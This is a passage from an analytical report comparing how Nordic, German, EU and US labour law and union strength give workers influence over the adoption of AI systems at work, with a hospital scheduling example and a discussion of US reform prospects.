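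Under this agreement, management must discuss important changes in production and working methods with union representatives as early as possible, and before it makes decisions that affect jobs or working conditions. Management must give reasons if it rejects their arguments, and both sides sign minutes of the meeting. When LO believes that a change would breach a collective agreement, it can ask NHO to postpone the change until the two organisations have met, which must happen within a week of a written request. Management has a duty to "discuss" changes rather than negotiate them, so the unions' role is consultative, although having to give reasons makes it harder for managers to ignore the unions' arguments.

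A supplementary agreement on technology, which grew out of a data agreement of 1975, adds five things that bear on AI:

- The employer must inform representatives early about systems used to plan and carry out work, including long-term plans and pilot projects, in language that non-specialists understand.
- It must define what a new computer system is for, and may use the system for something else only after discussing it with the representatives.
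- Employees may elect a special technology representative, who has access to all documentation on the equipment and programs concerned.
- Representatives may consult outside experts if management agrees, normally at the employer's expense.
- Before the employer makes its final choice, the two sides "should" discuss how employees can help to develop or select the system.

The second item is unusually relevant to AI. Under it, a call centre that bought software to route calls would need another discussion before using the software to rate agents. The fifth comes closest to giving workers a part in design, but it is the weakest, because the word "should" makes the discussion a recommendation rather than a requirement.

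Under a separate rule on monitoring, the employer must discuss the need for a control measure, its design, its introduction and any substantial change to it. The parties must also evaluate such measures regularly, and either can propose a local agreement on how the company uses them.

The penalties are modest compared with the duties. A joint tribunal can fine an employer up to NOK 300,000, roughly $30,000, for a gross breach of the main rules on discussion and information. The fine goes to a joint fund of LO and NHO, although a party can separately claim compensation for financial loss. The cap was already NOK 300,000 in an older English edition of their agreement, so inflation has reduced its value. Breaching the technology agreement or the monitoring rule does not in itself expose an employer to the fine, so a union that wants an employer fined over a new AI system has to show a gross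 breach of the general duty to discuss changes.

These texts predate modern AI and have changed little in the latest revisions. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) extends the basic agreement to the end of 2029, subject to approval by both organisations, and lists no changes to the technology agreement. LO has a nearly identical technology agreement with Virke, which represents employers in retail, services and other industries. LO and Virke's *The Basic Agreement 2022-2025* (2022) calls the special representative a "computer shop steward".

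A joint committee reviewed that text before its renewal, and LO and Virke's *Protokoll* (2026) reproduces its report. The committee found "computer-based systems" old-fashioned and proposed "digital solutions". The parties adopted the new term and noted that the substance stayed the same. The committee also thought that AI was worth following and that the two sides might need to meet about it during the new agreement, which runs to the end of 2029. It noted that LO and NHO had discussed their own technology agreement in 2022 and changed one word. Broad wording has probably helped the agreement to last. But a right to read a program's documentation is less useful if the program is a machine-learning model whose makers cannot fully explain its output.

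Other unions have their own agreements. *The main agreement NITO*, between NITO and NHO, covers engineers and technologists from 2026 to 2029 and contains much the same duty to discuss changes and explain rejections. Its chapter on these duties does not provide for a fine.

### Norwegian law on systems at work

The Working Environment Act is the main source of rights for the many Norwegians whose employer has no collective agreement. One of the Act's purposes is a standard of welfare that keeps up with technological development (Arbeidstilsynet, *Working Environment Act*, the labour inspectorate's English text).

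To serve this aim, Section 4-2 requires employers to keep employees and their representatives informed about the systems used to plan and carry out work, train them to understand those systems, and let them take part in designing them. When a reorganisation significantly affects employees' working situation, Lovdata's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (2005) requires the employer to ensure the "necessary information, participation and competence development".

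As written, section 4-2 gives employees a larger role in design than the Swedish Act does, and it applies whether or not there is a union contract. But it does not specify how much participation is enough or what employees can design when the employer buys a finished product. The labour inspectorate can order an employer to comply and impose fines that grow until it does, but neither power gives employees a veto.

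Chapter 8 of the Act adds a general duty to inform and consult for employers with at least 50 employees. According to *Co-determination*, a guide by the researchers' union Forskerforbundet, this duty covers decisions that may significantly change how employees' work is organised or their conditions of employment. Since January 2024 the Act has also contained rules for corporate groups, which matter when a parent company selects software for all its subsidiaries. LO and NHO have asked a committee to work out by the end of 2026 how these rules fit with their agreement.

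### Denmark and Finland

Denmark relies on the Cooperation Agreement between its main confederations of employers and unions. Companies with at least 35 employees must set up a cooperation committee, with equal numbers of managers and employee representatives, if management or a majority of the employees wants one. Management must inform the committee early enough for employees' ideas to influence the decision. If a new technology would be a substantial change, the committee assesses its technical, financial, staffing, training and environmental consequences.

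Management and workers must try to agree, but management makes the final decision, so this is again consultation. The two confederations first try to settle disputes themselves. Disputes that go to arbitration can end in a fine. A separate agreement on monitoring generally requires employers to give six weeks' notice before introducing a new control measure. Public employers have similar committees under their own agreements.

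Finland's Co-operation Act of 2021 sets out two procedures. The first is a continuing dialogue in which employers and employee representatives regularly discuss the company's prospects, staffing and skills. The second is "change negotiations", which employers must hold when they are considering dismissals or essential changes to tasks, working methods or working hours. If these talks fail, the employer decides. Employees dismissed or laid off without proper negotiations can claim compensation, originally capped at €35,000 each, and other breaches can lead to a fine. Since July 2025, most of the Act has applied only to employers with at least 50 employees, up from 20.

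| Rule | Level of influence over a new system | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: Co-Determination Act, section 11 | Negotiation | Damages |
| Norway: basic agreement between LO and NHO | Consultation, with reasons for a refusal | Fine of up to NOK 300,000 for a gross breach |
| Norway: Working Environment Act, section 4-2 | At least consultation, including on design | Orders and accumulating fines |
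| Denmark: Cooperation Agreement | Consultation, with a duty to seek agreement | Fine through arbitration |
| Finland: Co-operation Act | Negotiation over essential changes, otherwise consultation | Compensation to employees who lose work, or a fine |

Employees in all four countries can also get seats on company boards. The threshold is 25 employees in Sweden, more than 30 in Norway, 35 in Denmark and 150 in Finland, where employers and employees may agree on representation in a different body. Employee members are a minority and normally must act in the company's interests. They can question an AI strategy or a large investment early, but a board is unlikely to discuss details such as how a scheduling tool counts night shifts.

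### European Union rules

European Union law sets minimum requirements for these national systems. A 2002 directive requires member states to ensure that larger employers inform and consult employees about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. States may apply it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Norway is not an EU member but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of EU law to it. It implements the directive through Chapter 8 of its Working Environment Act.

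The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. High-risk uses include recruitment, promotion and dismissal decisions, performance monitoring, and allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. A system that assigns nurses' shifts using only qualifications and availability might not count as high-risk, but one that favours nurses with good attendance records probably would.

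This duty gives workers the lowest level of influence, because an employer can meet it after buying the system and without asking for anyone's opinion. The Act leaves stronger national rules and collective agreements in place, so the duty adds little for most unionised Nordic workers. It could matter more to employees without a union. Employers who breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, far more than Norway's maximum fine for failing to consult.

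The duty was to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the employment uses on the list. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives August 2028 as the date for the other high-risk systems, those built into regulated products. The AI Act binds Norwegian employers only once the EEA's joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement and Norway passes legislation to apply it. The Norwegian government put a draft law out for consultation in 2025.

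The General Data Protection Regulation applies in all four countries. It took effect in the European Union in May 2018 and in Norway that July, through the EEA Agreement and a new Personal Data Act. Employers must tell employees how they use their data. For certain fully automated decisions with serious effects, they must also explain the logic involved and let a person review the result. Before high-risk processing, an employer must assess its impact and ask for the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives employers a good deal of discretion. Still, the assessment can produce a written account of the system that a union would otherwise struggle to get.

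### One scheduling system at three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals want AI software that forecasts how many patients each ward will have and assigns nurses' shifts to match. The supplier controls the forecasting model, but each hospital can set some rules, such as the longest run of night shifts and how much weight to give nurses' own requests. The table shows where the law gives nurses a chance to change the design, including those settings.

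| Stage | Non-union American hospital | Unionised private American hospital | Swedish hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | None | None, unless the contract provides one | Yes, if the plan is already a significant change |
| Writing the requirements | None | Through contract talks, if the timing fits | Yes, the best opportunity |
| Buying the system | None | Doubtful | Yes, but mostly a choice between finished products |
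| Introducing it | None | Yes, for shift rules and settings | Yes, for shift rules and settings |
| Changing it later | None | Yes, if hours or conditions change | Yes, but the union may have to ask |

At the non-union American hospital, managers can take every step alone. They might ask a few nurses to test the software, and the nurses' comments could improve it, but the hospital chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers. A standing committee of nurses that makes proposals to management about schedules could break the federal ban on employer-dominated labour organisations. Some states, including Texas and Illinois, require hospitals to have staffing committees with nurse members. These committees deal with how many nurses a ward needs, which may affect what the software has to achieve, but they do not give nurses a general right to help choose it. Federal law protects nurses who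 protest together against the new schedules, but the hospital has no duty to negotiate with them.

The unionised American hospital has to bargain over hours, a mandatory subject, but it can argue that buying forecasting software is a management decision. If its contract limits consecutive night shifts, the hospital cannot loosen that limit before the contract expires unless the union agrees, whatever the software recommends, so the nurses have co-decision on this point. If the contract lets management set schedules as it sees fit, the union may have waived its right to bargain over the change.

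The hospital would probably choose a supplier and announce a launch date before meeting the union. The nurses could then ask for advance notice of schedules, a person who can overrule the software and a limit on last-minute changes. Some of these requests would change the software's settings, but the forecasting model would stay as it is unless the hospital chose to raise the matter with the supplier. The nurses could press for more when the contract expires, and they could strike after giving ten days' notice.

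Most Swedish hospitals belong to regional governments, which usually have to buy software through a public tender. A plan to let software set nurses' shifts would probably be a significant change in working conditions, so the region would have to negotiate with the nurses' union before deciding on it. The best time to negotiate is before the region publishes the tender, when the union can still ask for a requirement that the software explain each assignment or let nurses swap shifts. Procurement rules limit how far the region can change its requirements once suppliers have started to bid. A region might postpone the talks by arguing that a tender only explores the market, but the union could reply that the requirements already contain the important choices.

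Swedish work environment law also entitles safety representatives to take part in planning new working methods, so they can raise the effect of irregular nights on sleep while the region is still writing the requirements. If the union and the region disagree, the national union can take over the talks. The region then decides, and it might reject everything the nurses asked for. The nurses would have no veto over the software, although they might have one under section 38 if the new schedules led the hospital to bring in agency nurses.

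A year later, the supplier adds a feature that predicts which nurses will call in sick and gives them fewer popular shifts. The Swedish union can demand talks before the hospital switches it on, if the union hears about it in time. From December 2027, the AI Act should help ensure that it does, because the feature allocates work based on individual behaviour. The American union can demand bargaining because the feature changes its members' hours, except where its contract waived that right. The non-union nurses may not find out about the feature until they see their schedules.

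## The power explanation: organised strength matters more than the statute

Nordic employers can nearly always go ahead when talks fail, so they could easily treat the talks as a formality. According to the power explanation, they take the talks seriously because the union represents much of the workforce, has agreements with their competitors and can make the next pay round difficult.

Virginia Doellgast, who studies employment relations at Cornell University, has developed this idea for AI. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) names three conditions that help workers to influence technology. The first is that the employer cannot easily escape its workforce, for example by outsourcing the work. The second is that workers have a collective voice, such as a union with bargaining rights. The third is that unions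 also organise people at the edges of the workforce, such as temporary and subcontracted staff, whom an employer could otherwise use to undercut everyone else. According to the power explanation, a right to be consulted achieves little without these conditions, though laws can help to create all three.

### Where Nordic unions get their strength

If a call-centre company agrees never to discipline agents over the scores software gives them, and rivals that make no such promise run their centres more cheaply, the company has a reason to refuse next time or to keep the union out. An agreement for the whole industry removes much of that reason. Harvard Magazine's *A Gut Renovation for U.S. Labor Law* (2020), an article on a plan to rewrite American labour law, gives this as a main advantage of bargaining by industry. But the advantage extends only to what the agreement covers. An agreement on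 pay does not stop companies from competing through harsher monitoring, and no national agreement binds a call centre abroad.

High membership also pays for expertise, since dues from half or more of an industry's employees can fund lawyers, economists and full-time negotiators whom a single workplace could not afford. A national union that has negotiated over the same scheduling product at a dozen employers can tell a small local club which settings those employers agreed to.

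Union-run unemployment funds bring in members who might not have joined for bargaining alone, but they explain only part of the higher Nordic membership, since Norwegian unions have many members without them.

Nordic employers accepted unions early and won concessions in return. Under Denmark's September Agreement of 1899 and Sweden's December Compromise of 1906, employers recognised the unions, and the unions recognised the employer's right to direct and allocate work. Collective agreements also protect companies from strikes while in force, and an employers' association stops a union from pressuring member companies one at a time.

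Nordic unions can make it hard for an employer to stay outside the system, but they cannot always force a determined one to join. The metalworkers' union IF Metall called a strike at Tesla's Swedish workshops in October 2023 because the company would not sign a collective agreement. Dockers refused to unload Tesla's cars and postal workers stopped delivering its licence plates, but two years later the company still had not signed.

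### How American employers can avoid unions

American unions organise one workplace at a time, so a unionised employer may face costs that its competitors do not, which gives each employer a reason to resist. Winning an election does not guarantee the union a contract. At a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026, Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, put the average time from recognition to a first contract at 431 days. Gruenberg (2026), in *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*, a report for a strongly pro-union outlet, adds that workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York have waited four years. An employer can replace its warehouse software several times in that period. The employer must bargain from the start, but the union has no contract to enforce and often too little support for a strike.

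Employers can also avoid bargaining by outsourcing work. A bank that moves its call centre to a contractor may still choose the software that scores the agents, but a union at the contractor can usually bargain only with the contractor. Doellgast and colleagues expect AI to make outsourcing easier, because cloud computing and software that supervises staff remotely give companies more choice about where and through whom they employ people. Swedish unions' veto over the use of outside workers limits this kind of outsourcing.

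### What American unions gave up after the war

American unions once asked for a say in how companies were run. In November 1945 the United Auto Workers (UAW) struck General Motors for a 30% pay rise with no increase in car prices. Its negotiator, Walter Reuther, told the company to open its books if it could not afford this. General Motors refused to bargain over prices or show its accounts, and after 113 days the union settled for a rise of 18.5 cents an hour.

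The 1946 elections produced a Republican Congress, which passed the Taft-Hartley Act the following year. The Act banned most secondary boycotts, the kind of action that Swedish dockers later took against Tesla. It also removed supervisors' bargaining rights and allowed states to ban contracts that require all workers represented by a union to help pay its costs.

In 1950 the UAW signed a five-year contract with General Motors that became known as the Treaty of Detroit. Workers received pensions, health insurance, protection against inflation and an annual raise linked to technological progress. The company got predictable labour costs and kept control over investment and production methods. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast made a similar trade in 1960, accepting new ways of handling cargo in return for job guarantees and money for early retirement.

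This history only partly supports the power explanation. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and the UAW had organised nearly all production workers at the big car companies. They used that strength to win money and security, and left decisions about machinery to management. Swedish unions had made much the same trade in 1906, but they reopened it in the 1970s, when their membership was still growing and a Social Democratic government took up their demand for the Co-Determination Act. American unions were by then in decline, and in 1978 they could not get even a modest labour law reform through the Senate. Strength seems to have mattered, but so did what unions asked for and whether they had allies in government.

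### Deutsche Telekom and American telecom companies

The most detailed evidence on organised workers and AI comes from Germany rather than the Nordic countries. German works councils co-decide how management uses technology to monitor performance, a power that Nordic unions generally lack.

Doellgast and Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), describe the results at Deutsche Telekom in Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. A 2010 agreement required the company to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, so its own employees had less to fear from efficiency projects. In the mid-2010s the works council spent eight months studying how new digital tools would affect staff, and then negotiated a set of procedures:

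- Management consults the works council before it buys new technology, and the two sides decide together whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate over it.
- Management draws up a plan of coming digital projects, and the two sides negotiate over their effects on jobs, service and the content of work.
- A joint expert group reviews how the company analyses employee data, and a joint ethics committee reviews AI systems.

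Other agreements limit supervisors' access to individual performance data and require them to use it to develop staff rather than discipline them. Call-centre agents may choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up answers during calls. Most use it, and they have helped correct its mistakes. Since 2024 a scheduling tool has built rosters from shifts that employees choose.

These arrangements begin before an employer buys a tool, which American effects bargaining rarely does. Most of the rules govern how managers use a tool rather than how a developer builds it, but the arrangements have changed at least one system, where call-centre agents improved the information the assistant gives. Managers reported better service and more problems solved on the first call, but their reports cannot show how much of the improvement came from worker participation rather than from the tools.

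American telecom workers have won some of the same things. The CWA has organised joint committees on technological change since the 1950s, and its agreements with companies such as AT&T and Verizon provide retraining and limit discipline based on call times. But Doellgast and Geiser note that such agreements protect only a minority of workers, even in the industries where they exist, and that American unions have weaker bargaining rights. Geiser's union is a party to the American agreements, so she has an interest in the policies the two recommend, but in arguing for them they are frank about how few workers American unions cover.

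The Deutsche Telekom case supports the legal explanation at least as well as the power explanation. Managers consulted early partly because a statute lets the works council oppose an expensive system after they have bought it. Only about 15% of German employees belong to a union, a far smaller share than in any Nordic country. On the other hand, Deutsche Telekom is a former state monopoly with a well-organised workforce, and many German companies have a weak works council or none.

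### A Norwegian union that needed a regulator

Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecom companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023) summarises the study for Cornell. The German works council won early consultation and rules on monitoring much like those at Deutsche Telekom. The Norwegian union had two disputes with management, one over AI-enabled software that increased surveillance and one over video recording of employees' screens. When they could not reach a compromise, the union complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled the monitoring system illegal. The ruling led management to resume negotiations.

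Management held out against the Norwegian union until a regulator intervened. If union membership mattered most, that union should have needed less outside help than its German counterpart. Doellgast concludes that "legal rights are crucial" to workers' say over technology. She thinks the Norwegian route is less efficient, but points out that Norway's data protection law covers all workers, including those without a collective agreement.

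Still, somebody had to recognise that the screen recording might be unlawful, bring a complaint and use the ruling in negotiations. An individual agent could have complained, but would have risked annoying the employer and would have had no standing to negotiate afterwards. The case suggests that organisation helps workers use their rights, which is a weaker claim than that organisation matters more than rights.

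### Evidence from more countries

The study by Doellgast and colleagues for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, covers cases on five continents, drawing on interviews, archives, earlier research and news reports. The cases concern AI's effects on jobs and skills, algorithmic management, and conditions for the people who produce AI, such as content moderators. Negotiations and consultations worked better where limited exit, collective voice and inclusive solidarity were present.

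The cases cover an impressive range, but the team interpreted them using the three conditions from an earlier book by Doellgast, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. A stronger test would be to pick similar companies in advance, some with these conditions and some without, and compare what happened to the same kind of software in each.

Surveys can cover far more workplaces, though in less depth. In *AI on the Workplace*, Domadenik Muren and Končan used answers from workers in manufacturing and finance to ask whether companies with worker representation are more likely to use AI. Their draft, which they label "very preliminary", describes its sample inconsistently. The abstract lists over 3,800 workers in nine countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while the methods section lists 5,334 workers in seven (Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the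 United Kingdom and the United States), plus a separate survey in Slovenia.

In five of the seven countries, workers with union representatives were significantly more likely to report that their company used AI, after controlling for company size, industry and attitudes to AI. The exceptions were the United Kingdom and the United States. The American estimate is almost the same size as the German one but less precise, so it does not show that American unions have a different effect. In every country except France and Ireland, companies that consulted employees about AI were also more likely to use it.

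These results are evidence against the belief that unions keep AI out of workplaces. But we can infer little from them about workers' influence, because a company can adopt AI without changing anything its workers object to. Cause and effect are also unclear. Companies with no plans for AI have little reason to consult anyone about it, and large, stable employers may be more likely to have both unions and new software. The sample includes no Nordic countries.

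### What the comparisons cannot separate

Nordic countries have high union membership, broad collective agreements, consultation rights, strong employers' associations and generous unemployment benefits. Comparing them with the United States cannot show which of these matters most for worker participation in AI development, because the United States differs on every one. Adding Germany helps a little, since it combines low union membership with strong consultation rights, but Deutsche Telekom is not a typical German employer.

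Law and union power also shape each other. Swedish unions were strong enough to obtain the Co-Determination Act, which gave them a reason to be in every important meeting. Taft-Hartley weakened American unions, which then lacked the votes to reverse it. Asking what would happen if only the law or only union power changed may be more useful than asking which came first.

Comparisons within one country, such as Norway, would come closer to an answer. Norway's statutory right to take part in designing systems covers employees with and without a collective agreement. If workers without an agreement had much less influence over software than workers in similar jobs with one, that would considerably strengthen the power explanation. The gap could partly reflect other differences, however, because workplaces without agreements tend to be smaller and unionised workers also have rights under the basic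 agreements.

### The PRO Act and bargaining by industry

If weak organisation is the main problem, adding technology to the list of bargaining subjects would not solve it. Reformers who hold this view want to make unions easier to form and harder for employers to avoid. Their main federal bill is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act (PRO Act). It would:

- fine companies that break labour law, and ban compulsory meetings at which employers argue against unions
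- send a first contract to arbitration if the two sides cannot agree in time
- bar employers from permanently replacing strikers
- override the laws in 26 states that let workers avoid paying for the union that represents them
- make it harder to classify employees as independent contractors.

An expanded version heads the AFL-CIO's agenda for the new Congress. *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that the federation's president, Liz Shuler, also demanded "humans in control" of AI and an end to "robot bosses".

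The bill addresses most of the ways American employers avoid unions, but unions would still bargain with one employer at a time. Its effect on membership is hard to predict. Calemine illustrated its benefits with a workforce that was 30% unionised, three times the present share but only half of Denmark's. According to the Center for American Progress, evidence from Canada suggests that the narrower Faster Labor Contracts Act, which speeds up first contracts, would raise private-sector membership only slightly.

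That is why several think tanks want to add sectoral bargaining, which the PRO Act does not include, as Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* notes. In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate standards with many employers, and those standards bind every workplace in an industry or region, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. The plan in Harvard Magazine would start such talks once 5,000 workers, or 10% of an industry's workforce, belonged to a union or similar organisation.

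Two proposals from autumn 2026 apply the idea to AI. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October, argues that high membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers during technological change. In November, the Roosevelt Institute asked Congress to lift the federal rule that keeps states out of private-sector bargaining, but only for talks with several employers about AI and related technologies. This change would be much narrower than rewriting the National Labor Relations Act and would let states try different systems.

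Another option is a public board with worker and employer members. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* cites California's Fast Food Council, which can set binding standards on pay and working conditions, and suggests similar bodies for programming, human resources and finance. These industries are highly exposed to AI and have few union members, so organising them one employer at a time would be slow. States have more freedom where workers fall outside federal labour law. In 2026 Illinois became the third state in two years to create a new bargaining system, which covers rideshare drivers.

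A sectoral agreement could ban certain uses of AI or require every employer to consult staff before buying it, but it could not by itself supply the local representatives who, in Nordic workplaces, discuss individual systems with management. An American call centre covered by an industry standard but without a union might have good rules on monitoring and still have no representative to ask management why the software penalises long calls.

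Some union supporters have other doubts. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* questions how the system would work if the parties deadlocked or a hostile administration ran it, and how to stop minimum standards from becoming maximum ones. It favours strengthening workplace unions first and letting them build up to industry bargaining, as they have in the past. That might produce more active local unions, but it depends on winning the workplace campaigns that American unions have mostly been losing.

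### The case against these reforms

Business groups object that the bills would take choices away from employees as well as employers. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Keeping Workers in the Dark*, Redmond (2026) argues that workers decide better when they hear from both sides, and that managers know things about the business that a union may not mention. Redmond is criticising agreements in which employers promise to stay neutral, but the argument also applies to the PRO Act's ban on compulsory meetings. It supports the employer's right to speak more strongly than it supports making employees attend, since an employer could still put its case in voluntary meetings or in writing.

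The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's other main objection, in *Faster Labor Contracts Act* (2026), is that the government could use arbitration to impose a contract without a vote by the employees it covers. An arbitrator who knows little about a company might also write poor rules on its software, and neither side could easily change them. But federal law does not guarantee employees a vote on a negotiated contract either, although most unions hold one. Workers also have no contract to vote on if their employer delays for years.

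Republicans on the House committee also attacked the ban on permanently replacing strikers. Virginia Foxx, a former chair of the committee, said that under the PRO Act "unions would win every strike". This is an exaggeration, because employers could still hire temporary replacements or wait, as Tesla has in Sweden. But the ban would strengthen unions in disputes, and a union with a credible strike threat could demand a say in technology decisions that current law lets management make alone.

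### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, their choice for Speaker, has promised to pursue the PRO Act within the first 100 days to one year, according to MeidasTouch Network (2026). The House passed earlier versions in 2020 and 2021, but both stalled in the Senate.

The same is likely to happen again, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and Democrats will have 56, including two independents. Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* reports that Schumer, who kept his post as their leader on 1 December, has not committed to abolishing the rule. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but strict limits on their content would probably exclude most of the PRO Act.

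President Trump could also veto the bill. Stevenson calculates in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that Democrats would need the support of 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him if everyone voted. Law360's *Labor Eyes Progress As Dems Seize Control Of Congress* reports that labour advocates are already looking to the period after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

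A narrower pro-union bill, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, has a better chance. Seven Republicans joined every House Democrat in June 2026 to bring it to a vote (Meyerson 2026, *How a Pro-Worker Bill May Advance in the House*), and the House passed it that month. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January, the new House will have to start again. The law firm Littler expects Congress mostly to scrutinise federal agencies and prepare future legislation, while newly Democratic states pass labour laws of their own (*The Midterms Are Over. What’s Next for Labor and Employment Policy?*). Federal law would still prevent those states from creating Nordic-style bargaining for most private-sector workers.

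## The management explanation: speed, control and doubts about the benefit

American employers could invite unions to discuss AI systems before buying them, but seldom do. According to the management explanation, employers expect such talks to take time, reduce their control and improve little.

### The case for deciding alone

In a 1981 brief to the Supreme Court in *First National Maintenance*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that decisions beyond wages, hours and working conditions belonged to management alone. It called bargaining over such decisions "unlikely to be useful, but likely to be obstructive or destructive" (quoted in EPI's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*).

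Some economists reach a similar conclusion from the risks that owners take. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), a review of research, sets out the argument. Owners receive whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else, so they have the most direct interest in its growth. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers with a share of control would use it to take more of the company's income for themselves. Suppose a company spends $10 million on software. Workers who can block the system can then demand higher pay for cooperating. Investors who expect this will put their money elsewhere, and everyone ends up poorer. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

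Workers also take risks. A call-centre agent may spend five years learning one company's products, and little of that knowledge is useful to another employer. Some economists therefore expect workers to put more effort into learning such skills if they have a say in decisions, because management would then find it harder to break promises about pay and promotion.

AI has given employers a newer argument, that worker participation is too slow. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for heads of human resources, Brenscheidt (2026) writes that AI moves at the pace of software, which is faster than the governance process of co-determination. German works councils have co-decision rights over systems that could monitor employees, even if the employer does not plan to use them that way. Talks on data protection, performance and training may run at the same time, and could reopen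 whenever a model is retrained.

Brenscheidt's own advice partly solves this problem. The guide recommends agreements that cover categories of use instead of named products, and that require new talks for material changes but only notice and time for review for minor updates. The two sides could still disagree about whether a feature that rates agents' tone of voice is a minor update. But the objection is weaker against Nordic rules, which seldom let a union block a system.

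Things other than negotiation can also delay AI. *Employees Use AI*, a research summary from the German economics institute ZEW, reports that more than half of German employees already use AI at work, mostly without their employer having formally introduced it. Slow negotiations may be holding back official systems, or companies may simply be slow to introduce them, and the survey cannot show which. Either way, avoiding negotiation does not in itself give an employer control over how staff use AI.

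Employers also worry about confidentiality, since a purchase can involve prices, a planned reorganisation or a supplier's trade secrets. This is a good reason to limit who sees a contract, but a weaker reason to withhold what workers mostly need to know, which is what a monitoring system records and how managers will use the results. European companies already share financial and strategic information with employee board members, and Swedish employers can demand confidentiality from a union. Brenscheidt acknowledges that German works councils depend on what the employer chooses to disclose and often receive only general descriptions.

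More evidence supports the doubt about expertise. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies with works councils in 2025 and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Of the councils, 51% had done nothing to build their knowledge of AI, down from 70% a year earlier. Only 17% had used their right to bring in an outside expert at the company's expense.

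But management is partly responsible for this ignorance. Among councils at companies that use AI, only 37% said management had given them enough information to understand the systems. Brenscheidt points out that employers may not fully understand a supplier's product either. Much of what workers can contribute is knowledge of the job. A call-center agent does not need to understand machine learning to explain that confusing bills cause long calls.

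### Why Nordic employers accept negotiation

Nordic employers have kept the right to direct work, so negotiation takes some time but leaves them most of their control. In surveys that Klas Levinson published in 2000, 80–90% of Swedish managers approved of workplace representation, believing it made decisions "better rooted among employees". They rejected the claims that it slows decisions or wastes resources. Among company directors, 61% thought employee board members benefited the company and only 9% thought they harmed it. These surveys are old, and managers who have always had to negotiate may have grown used to it. Still, the Swedish managers had experienced the delays that the Chamber of Commerce warned about and did not find them serious.

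Industry-wide bargaining makes cooperation easier, because much of the conflict over pay takes place outside the company. An American manager in a unionized company usually deals with the same people on pay and technology, and so has more reason to see any concession as a loss.

EPI traces the Nordic system to long strikes and to social democratic parties with close ties to the unions, so employer goodwill alone does not explain it. Many employers still resist when they can. Under Finnish law, workers have to ask for certain kinds of representation, and those in eligible companies who had not asked most often gave their employer's opposition as the reason.

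Employers' associations may exaggerate employers' opposition, though. In Germany they officially oppose compulsory employee seats on boards, yet 71% of executives in one survey opposed abolishing the rule that gives workers a minority of seats. The political scientist Thomas Paster suggests that the associations speak for the firmest opponents, who have the most to gain from abolition. Companies that like having employee board members have less reason to defend the law, since they could keep them without it.

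The strongest support for the management explanation comes from differences between employers under the same law. Every works council in the survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack had the same basic legal rights, yet only 53% reported taking part in introducing new technology, and 35% in planning it. In the other half of companies, councils had to fight repeatedly for involvement that the law already guaranteed. Jäger and colleagues cite research showing that foreign-owned companies in Germany have much less cooperative relations with their works councils than German-owned ones. Managers' attitudes therefore affect whether workers take part, even where the law gives workers a veto.

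However, attitudes are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the United States and the Nordic countries. In a 2015 survey of executives around the world, Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries ranked on average in the 94th percentile for cooperative labour relations, and the United States in the 79th. American executives consider their labour relations fairly cooperative, perhaps because most of their workplaces have no union.

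### What co-determination does to companies and workers

The best economic evidence comes from reforms that gave or removed rights at some companies but not others, because economists can compare similar companies before and after the change. These natural experiments don't assign rights at random, but they come closer to it than a simple comparison of companies with and without worker representatives. The review by Jäger and colleagues relies mainly on three of them.

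| Reform | Workers' right | Effect of the right on wages (95% confidence interval) | Effect on job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994: abolished for new shareholder corporations | Minority of board seats | +1.0% (−1.9% to +3.9%) | No effect on overall staff turnover |
| Finland, 1990: introduced at companies with at least 150 employees | Minority of board seats | +1.6% (−0.2% to +3.4%) | Moves from the company into unemployment or out of work fell by 2 percentage points |
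| Finland, 2008: extended to companies with 20 to 30 employees | Workplace representation | None found | None found |

Neither wage increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. A separate study of Norwegian boards found no effect on wages. In Germany and Finland, board seats had no significant effect on productivity, profits or how much capital companies used, and some estimates were slightly positive. German workplaces with works councils do not invest less than others, contrary to what the hold-up theory predicts. Recent studies associate works councils with somewhat higher wages and generally higher productivity, but most of this evidence is correlational.

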